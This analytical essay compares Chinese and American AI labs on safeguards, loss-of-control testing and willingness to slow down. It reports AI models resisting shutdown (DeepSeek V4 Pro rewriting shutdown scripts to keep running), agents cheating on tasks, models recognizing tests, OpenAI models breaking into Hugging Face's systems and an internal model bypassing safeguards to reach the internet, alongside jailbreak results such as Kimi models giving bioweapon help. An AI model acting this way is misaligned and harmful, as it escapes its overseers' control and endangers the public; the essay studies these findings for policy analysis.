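Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worse. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute tested it together and published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its limited skill made it less dangerous. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one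 of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

A lack of skill gives only temporary protection. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the British institute's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare". After that, the hacking abilities of today's best models may be available without the same safeguards.

In July the security company Mindgard also found that two of Moonshot's Kimi models would explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations once testers had jailbroken them. By late September Moonshot was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard, and it told the BBC that it welcomed outside input (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*).

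The next month Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but had not solved the problem of jailbreaks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% under attack. The attack worked for chemical, biological and cyber threats.

The 0.3% shows that Moonshot had thoroughly trained the model to refuse, whereas the DeepSeek model that Amodei described in early 2025 had no blocks at all. The 99.4% shows that this training stopped ordinary users but hardly hindered determined ones. If a lab can't make refusals hold, it makes sense to weaken the model's dangerous abilities instead, as Moonshot did with hacking, because a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model doesn't have.

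### A fair comparison with American models

Outside testers have found much stronger safeguards on the best American models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the rates were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's because the two groups used different attacks and requests, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 3% and 99%.

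Some of the difference comes from open weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. CAISI left these filters on for the American models when it compared their safeguards with those of GLM-5.2, because the public uses them with the filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without added filters, as anyone else could, and it warned that tests of the companies' own services might give different results.

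Filters make a large difference to Chinese models too. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that guardrails improved the model's resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the risk.

American models can also appear to have weak safeguards when their filters are off. SecureBio, an American group that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when its filters were off. The versions with full safeguards refused every time. If OpenAI had released the weights of that early version, testers might have described it much as they described Kimi.

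The Chinese labs are still responsible, because they chose to release the weights knowing that their filters would not be included. But the test results show how dangerous a released model is, which depends on the business decision to release the weights as well as on how much work the lab put into safety.

A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to how hard its models are to break. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, the easiest and the hardest of 24 models to break were both American. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Results can also change over time. SecureBio found that the same model can answer the same question differently on different days. But when its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) later followed models from ten developers for a month,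 most refused hazardous biology questions at a steady rate.

| Published | Tester | Chinese model | Result for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; American models, 8% |
| May 2026 | FAR.AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Failed 98% to 100% of the time in every domain |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to develop exploits |
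| July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | Did not stop attempts at hacking |
| November 2026 | Struppek and colleagues | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Complied with 0.3% of direct requests, and up to 99.4% under attack |

The table omits CAISI's November 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro because their main findings concern capabilities. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier.

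### Tests for loss of control

The tests above are almost entirely about whether a model will refuse to help a terrorist. Staying under human control is a different problem, since a model could refuse every request about weapons and still resist an attempt to shut it down.

Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers around the world. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk score on record had risen within a year in all four areas, with the largest increase, 50%, in loss of control.

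The scores did not divide neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk. Hacking, biological and chemical risks rose and then fell for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, while biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's. Concordia singled out the Grok family, from the American company xAI, for a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk.

In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. By August, the risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, though part of the rise may reflect a change of method, since Concordia launched a new version of its platform in July. The stagnation finding was about the industry, so it does not show that Chinese labs neglect loss of control more than American labs do. But it does mean that Chinese models'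 improvement in refusing harmful requests is not evidence of progress on control.

This risk is also harder to measure. Concordia partly relies on honesty scores as an early warning sign, since a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. In the 2025 results, only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% of models scored below 50.

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has tested for loss of control more directly. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed leading models in seven areas, including self-replication, deception and AI research without human control. No model crossed the lab's red lines, which mark intolerable risk, but some reached its yellow warning zone for self-replication and deception. The February 2026 edition added a test of whether models could replicate with limited resources and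 proposed ways to reduce the risks it identified. Chinese frontier labs can therefore read detailed work on these dangers by other Chinese researchers, some of it about their own models.

DeepSeek went further and paid for an outside assessment that covered the risk of loss of control. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had limited ability to replicate or improve itself, but that it rewrote shutdown scripts to stay running in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The model often recognized it was being tested, so these percentages may not match its behaviour in real use.

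Results for American models also vary widely. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which it treats as a sign of loss-of-control risk. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google released the two Gemini models within a week of each other, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

The American companies are further ahead in letting outsiders examine how they use AI internally. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot by the evaluation group METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against them. Assessors of DeepSeek's model could reach it only through its public interface or a similar one, so they could test its behavior but not examine how DeepSeek's staff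 supervise it.

Some Chinese organisations give loss of control less attention partly because they think it is far off. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT accepted in a 2025 report that AGI could lead to loss of control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. If systems started to misbehave, this judgment about timing could change quickly, while an outright denial of the risk might not.

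### From weak safeguards to intentions

Some Americans infer the Chinese state's motives directly from the test results. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contrasts Western companies' attention to security with a Chinese approach that "appears to be driven by" the Party's wish to have competitive models as fast as possible. In this account, DeepSeek sacrificed protections to satisfy the Party.

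The Party may be responsible for the model's weak safeguards, but the weakness alone can't show that. A small startup short of staff and chips, and hurrying to catch up with OpenAI, would have released much the same model without any instruction from the Party. Nobody treats the ease of jailbreaking Nvidia's model as evidence of what the American government wants. Showing that the Party was responsible would require evidence of orders, incentives or pressure, which a jailbreak test doesn't provide.

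The results do support a narrower conclusion, that preventing misuse was a low priority. In 2026 DeepSeek released a model that failed against an attack that was already public, and most Chinese labs seem to have a handful of people working on alignment. Both are hard to explain otherwise. They support claim (a), that the labs do little serious private work, much better than missing documents do, at least for misuse and at least until the autumn.

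They reveal much less about what the labs' leaders believe. A lab's leaders might fear losing control of AI but still think refusals are pointless in an open model, because anyone can remove them. They might also think their models are too weak to be dangerous yet, and test results give that view some support. Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it examined, and Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in hacking.

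A private test is evidence that someone at the lab knew enough about a danger to look for it, but not that a bad result would have stopped a release. A lab might even run a hacking test to find out whether its model's hacking ability was worth advertising.

The best evidence would be a case in which a lab got a bad result and had to decide what to do. OpenAI faced this with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on the model on 30 October 2026. After SecureBio raised missing refusals on one test, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on it. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. It had changed the model in response to the result before release, but this was a repair rather than a decision to hold the model back.

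Moonshot's review after Mindgard's findings is the nearest Chinese equivalent, but people were already using those models. The review shows that the company responds to outside criticism, but not what it would have done if Mindgard had reported its findings before the launch. DeepSeek's commissioned assessment has the same drawback, because Concordia published it in late November and the tested version is dated August.

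CMLKevin and Sun offer the most direct evidence on whether the labs would slow down. Lab employees told them that people in the industry widely think slowing the development cycle is not worth it, even to fix flawed training tasks. This makes it doubtful that a Chinese lab would accept a long delay on its own. But the labs are presumably worried about falling behind competitors, and they would have much less reason to worry if the slowdown bound those competitors too.

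## Does publishing about safety predict restraint?

People who infer from a lab's silence that it will not slow down assume that labs worried about catastrophic risk say so, and that labs that say so hold back. The leading American companies publish far more about catastrophic risk than Chinese labs do, so their conduct tests the second assumption. The results in 2026 were mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both briefly delayed training for safety reasons, but Anthropic had also withdrawn its promise to pause and was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

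### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before most companies had a frontier safety framework. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that critics raised this decision again in November.

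Anthropic kept publishing about risk after that, including a risk report in August. In November, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is much looser than the one in the 2023 promise, which tied a pause to the safeguards for particular models. Outsiders could at least partly check those safeguards. Under the newer condition, Anthropic's leaders could still believe that safe AI is possible in general even if the safeguards for their next model were inadequate.

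Meanwhile, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate is rough. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that METR guessed AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders know about the acceleration only because Anthropic invited METR in.

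American companies have not always published on time either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. These lapses are weak evidence of whether the companies would slow down, but they show that even companies that regularly publish can go weeks without releasing a model card for a major model.

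### The accusation against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, a coalition of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It also says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company".

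*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories disagree about a great deal. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who wants it to go faster. A few signatories run or helped found other AI companies, so they may have commercial reasons to criticize Anthropic.

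The signatures show that many well-informed people do not accept Anthropic's publications as proof of restraint, but they are not evidence of how Anthropic behaves. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges rests on decisions like the one in February, which anyone can check without the statement. Americans who treat the absence of safety publications in China as proof of recklessness give such documents more weight than the signatories would.

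Amodei defended Anthropic's record twelve days later. He admitted to "many mistakes" but wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

### The delays of 2026

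OpenAI slowed down first. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then found early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its published safety framework. It described both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on the models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued.

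This is the best American evidence that publishing and restraint are connected. OpenAI had written down in advance what level of ability would worry it, a model seemed to reach that level, and the company slowed down. But the Hugging Face break-in happened at about the same time and might have caused the pause even without the framework. The threshold also did not keep such models off the market for long. In early November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to a headline from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

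OpenAI delayed training again in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier teams to safety projects.

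Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public but need not slow development, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Anthropic will therefore also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

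### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Comparing the delay with those gaps is a reasonable way to measure how much of its competitive position Anthropic might lose, but the delay seems to have a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

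The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The forecasters think the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

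The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it in place as AI took over more of the research. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, by only about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

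| Step | Median delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new frontier model | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Both columns come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But the delays are so small because most research carries on, and that reason doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei's September essay to propose slowing to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

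A delay that hurts a lab's business is evidence that the lab is sincere, even if it gains little time. The evidence is fairly strong for OpenAI. According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article about the August pause, the company was already disappointing investors with its slow revenue growth. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. It is less clear whether Anthropic's delay hurt its business. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, perhaps for unrelated reasons, so investors did not seem to think that he was conceding the race.

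### Why a company can warn and still race

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress. They also explained why their employers had not already slowed down: each company, and each country, is under intense pressure not to do so alone.

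A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, even though the company considers a 20% risk of disaster terrible and would gladly slow down if everyone else did.

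A company's publications would look much the same whether it believed this reasoning or used it as an excuse. Either way, they would be a poor guide to whether the company would slow down alone. They may be a better guide to whether it would support a slowdown that also bound its rivals, which is the kind that matters for the race argument.

Anthropic's strategy gives it another reason to keep up the pace. Amodei hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to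 improve their safety practices. If he is right, the most open company may go fast partly because it wants its safety work to influence others.

### What this implies about silent labs

The American record partly supports the original inference. The two companies that announced training delays, Anthropic and OpenAI, also have the best overall grades in the AI Safety Index. But they also build some of the most capable models, so they had more reason than most to be alarmed. OpenAI slowed down after its own models had broken out of their limits. A lab several months behind may not yet have a model alarming enough to make it delay, whatever it publishes about safety.

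Outsiders know about these delays because the companies announced them. A lab that says nothing about safety may be careless, but it may also be showing restraint privately. If DeepSeek had postponed a training run for six weeks to improve security, it might well have told nobody, and Americans would have concluded that it never slowed down.

Chinese labs have also shown some restraint without publishing safety frameworks. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights in stages. But neither step shows that the company that took it would develop models more slowly.

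If publishing about safety is only weakly related to restraint, silence usually is too, but how weakly depends on how common silence is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30% of all labs would hold back at a dangerous moment, as would 35% of labs that publish. If one lab in five publishes, about 29% of the silent labs would hold back, so knowing that a lab is silent barely changes the estimate of whether it would. If four in five publish, only 10% of the silent labs would hold back. Most Chinese labs were silent before autumn 2026, which is closer to the first case.

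### Verification and intention

Defenders of the argument from silence can fairly reply that a company cannot be held to a threshold it has not published. Critics could attack Anthropic for weakening its pledge only because the pledge was public, and outsiders could question OpenAI when Astra approached its published "Critical" level. DeepSeek has published no threshold or promise, so it could abandon any private precautions it has without outsiders noticing. Silence therefore matters a great deal in deciding whether to trust a lab, even if it is weak evidence of what the lab intends.

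Whether a lab intends to stop is a separate question from whether outsiders can check that it has. A lab might sincerely plan to stop at a dangerous level of capability but give outsiders no way to verify it. Another might have no wish to stop, but publish enough that it could not secretly continue. A government negotiating a mutual slowdown would find the second lab easier to deal with.

But published documents are not enough to verify a slowdown, even for American companies. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether Anthropic's delay was real, since the company might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Liu reports that people online had similar doubts about OpenAI's August pause. They asked what evidence would let them check the company's safety work, and worried that other labs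 would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

To answer such doubts, someone has to look inside the company. Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With enough access, they could check whether the computers meant for the next model were really being used for something else. A Chinese lab could give inspectors the same access without publishing anything, and they would learn more about its pace than they could from a system card.

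## What have Chinese officials and lab leaders said about slowing down?

Chinese officials and executives spoke often about the pace of AI in 2026, so Americans don't have to infer their views from the labs' failure to publish safety documents. Most of these speakers put development first, and they rejected the slowdown that American executives proposed in September. They also warned more openly than before that AI could escape human control, and some called for countries to work together to prevent this. Their statements are good evidence that China will not slow down on its own, but they don't show what it would do if the United States accepted the same limit.

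A statement about slowing down is more direct evidence of views on slowing down than a missing system card, which bears on the question only through several inferences. But statements can also mislead, because officials choose their words for an audience. A government that hoped for a deal on equal terms might denounce an unequal one to get a better offer.

### The reply to the American proposals

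According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked on 14 September about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". In these remarks he objected to Amodei's description of China as a threat, but did not say whether AI should develop more slowly. Lee describes a broader objection, reporting that the ministry dismissed Amodei's idea of a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, adds that the ministry thought the proposals aimed to preserve American technological supremacy.

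The state-run newspaper Global Times attacked the idea of a slowdown and concluded that American executives were trying to keep their dominance of the market. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion by going public, and that the company had committed to spend more than that on Amazon's cloud computing over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at the University of International Business and Economics, thought they also wanted to consolidate American "technological hegemony".

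The charge of containment has some basis. The slowdown Amodei wanted would keep American chip controls and a democratic lead, which would hold China in second place. Even a Chinese government that was terrified of losing control of AI might turn that down. The charge about commercial motives is less distinctively Chinese, since David Sacks made it too. Because a company can profit from good advice, that charge also has little bearing on whether a slowdown is a good idea.

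On the day Guo spoke, Global Times published another reaction, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026). In it, Xin Qiang of Fudan University complained that Americans' fear of China was pushing safety aside. He worried that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to build common rules and leave the major powers without basic safeguards. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told the newspaper that the United States would not constrain China's progress. State newspapers choose their experts carefully, so it was evidently acceptable to call for joint rules with the United States even while the foreign ministry was criticizing Amodei.

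Foreign observers also thought that China was mainly objecting to the terms. Lian Jye Su, the Omdia analyst who said China was not receptive to a pause shaped by American firms, told The News International that AI is a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set standards for AI. On this view, Beijing would have rejected a plan drafted by an American company whatever it contained.

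### Advisers and executives who put development first

Some Chinese experts object to slowing down on any terms. Several of them discussed the American proposals at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, according to Faisal's summary of a South China Morning Post report. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He did not want restrictions that hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another".

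The Carnegie Endowment (2024) names Gao as an early example of a prominent Chinese scientist who took the dangers of AI seriously, because in 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the potential risks of AGI and the technical measures needed to control them. If a lab director who had published nothing on safety had said that development was paramount, Americans might have put it down to ignorance. But Gao has studied the risks and published on them, and he still opposes slowing down.

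Gao thought regulators should make one exception and restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Many people who want a slowdown are worried about these systems, so the exception could be very large, depending on which systems regulators include. In Concordia AI's tests, for instance, DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes rewrote shutdown scripts to stay running, and regulators might disagree about whether that exceeds its design or is a bug.

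Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, raised a problem for any rule like Gao's. In his view, even the most advanced developers may be unable to tell when one of their models is about to break through its limits. If so, a regulator who restricts only models that have already crossed a boundary will act too late. To act in time, the regulator would have to slow or stop some models that would have turned out to be safe.

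Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought empirical evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than a handful of chief executives. He suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and plenty of room for innovation. But aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground a fleet, sometimes for more than a year. A country that regulated AI this way might greatly delay its most powerful models without adopting a policy of slowing down.

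Gao, Gong and Xue advise or study the government but do not speak for it, so their remarks are better evidence of what China's AI establishment thinks than of what Xi Jinping would agree to.

Among Chinese lab leaders, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has shown the plainest commitment to speed. Thompson describes a leaked transcript of an investor meeting at which Liang showed his devotion to AGI. That devotion makes DeepSeek unlikely to stop on its own, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Liang would accept a limit on every lab, because Amodei also intends to build extremely powerful AI and still wants the whole industry to build it more slowly. Liang was also seeking money from his audience, who would hardly have welcomed doubts about his main project.

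jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but have mostly not thought hard about superintelligence, the much more powerful systems that might follow. This could explain why their leaders sound relaxed about AI that improves itself. People who expect AI to level off near human ability will see self-improvement as a cheaper way to get there, while people who expect it to keep going will see a possible loss of control.

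Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, is less relaxed. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to guarantee safety for "not just one country, but for all the world". Zhipu is itself working to create the danger he wants help with, since it wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Anthropic is in a similar position. Cooperation could mean slowing down, but labs could also share test methods or report accidents without slowing down.

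### Xi Jinping on human control

In his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi referred to AI "loss of control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk specific to AI. Xi had raised the risk in January at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, but for future technologies in general.

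The change of wording matters because Chinese officials had long said that AI should be "controllable" (可控), which Arcesati says could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is harder to read as a remark about censorship or supply chains. Even so, she was not sure that China's leaders share the worries of foreign alignment researchers. Her best clue that they might was that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could mean he was thinking about flaws in the models themselves as well as their misuse.

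Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that Xi may have begun to talk this way because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Lu says that while those models lagged behind American ones, Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern and thought it was enough to regulate applications. If Lu is right, officials' earlier indifference is a poor guide to how they will act when Chinese models are more dangerous. But Lu also thinks China wants to look like a credible global leader, and leaves open whether action will follow.

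During his visit to Washington in September, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, and he repeated this in Shenzhen in November. Lee asks whose control he means. A ruler who fears losing power to a machine and one who fears losing it to his own citizens could both use that phrase. Thorbecke points out that the two fears can also lead to the same policy, because officials who publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering still have little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten the Party's grip on power.

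### Warnings without a call to slow down

Other official and semi-official texts also treat loss of control as a serious risk, and they recommend governing AI better rather than developing it more slowly.

The clearest example came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Four days after the Shanghai conference ended, the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* published a commentary titled "Who Takes the Blame if AI Escapes Control?" (Zhong Yan, 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*). Zhong explains the break-in with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth to do so. Zhong concludes that a system can be safe in every sentence it writes and still cause a disaster through thousands of small steps. Zhong quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely,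 gives the sceptic Yann LeCun's reply, and sides with those who call the risk real.

Zhong then says that people must never respond by refusing to develop AI, and should speed up governance as they develop it. The commentary calls on the world's leading companies to do research prudently and add guardrails to their models. It blames the break-in partly on the American habit of letting markets lead. The commentary, published on a Party website, thus accepts much of what American safety researchers believe about the danger and uses it to argue against American policy.

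jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan considers the wording on existential risk in *Qiushi*'s November article about an "intelligence explosion" the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Scientists have gone further in public. At a forum in Beijing in July, Yi Zeng, one of the experts who graded companies for the *AI Safety Index*, said there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and drive them extinct (观察者网, 2026, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*). He told the audience never to forget their responsibility to control it.

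The most detailed official document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the standards committee TC260 released in September. Thorbecke says it "explicitly adds" loss-of-control risks, but Sheehan and Singer had already found such risks in version 2.0, a year earlier, so the concern can't simply be a response to the American debate of autumn 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in early September that the internet regulator, which supervises the committee, had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. However, the framework is not binding.

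A September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, appeared in *Cybersecurity Magazine*, a journal affiliated with the internet regulator. According to Lee, Chen began with political security, describing hostile forces that use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare". He warned that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. He also wanted China to build up its own technology. Lee reads Chen as treating security as the political condition that allows development to continue.

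Someone who thinks this way has no reason to slow AI in general but would have good reason to stop a particular system that looked dangerous to the Party. Chen's essay is therefore strong evidence that China would not slow down voluntarily, but much weaker evidence about how the state would treat a model that had begun to resist its operators.

### Control against speed

Lee argues that Americans misread China because they expect to find their own debate there. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast models should improve given people's ability to test and secure them. In China, the main tension is between control and speed, and it concerns how AI spreads through society more than how powerful the best model is. Officials ask whether AI will weaken the Party's control over information, and how quickly factories, offices and local governments can adopt it.

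The Chinese government's "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The planning and industry ministries are central to carrying it out, and local officials have their own incentives to build computing centres and show results. A limit on training more powerful models would not necessarily hinder adoption, because a country can spread existing AI widely without developing anything better. But officials whose careers depend on these targets might still see such a limit as an obstacle.

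Some people in China worry about frontier risks in roughly the American sense. They include researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and academics who have joined global safety initiatives, and the science ministry has helped to issue trial rules for ethics review. Lee thinks this community has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Some leading Chinese experts set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's creation a pivotal moment but says it faces substantial domestic challenges.

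The army is another obstacle. It made the "intelligentization" of warfare a formal objective in 2019, and Lee finds little evidence in its public doctrine that it would support restraint.

This is a serious reason to doubt that Chinese safety researchers could bring about a slowdown by themselves. It is weaker evidence about what the state would do, because all these institutions answer to the same Party leadership. If Xi decided that self-improving AI threatened the Party, the researchers' lack of authority would matter little. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thinks Xi's July speech made clear that AI regulation had already moved up the government's agenda. She told DigiChina that she expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies can release.

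### What the state can make a lab do

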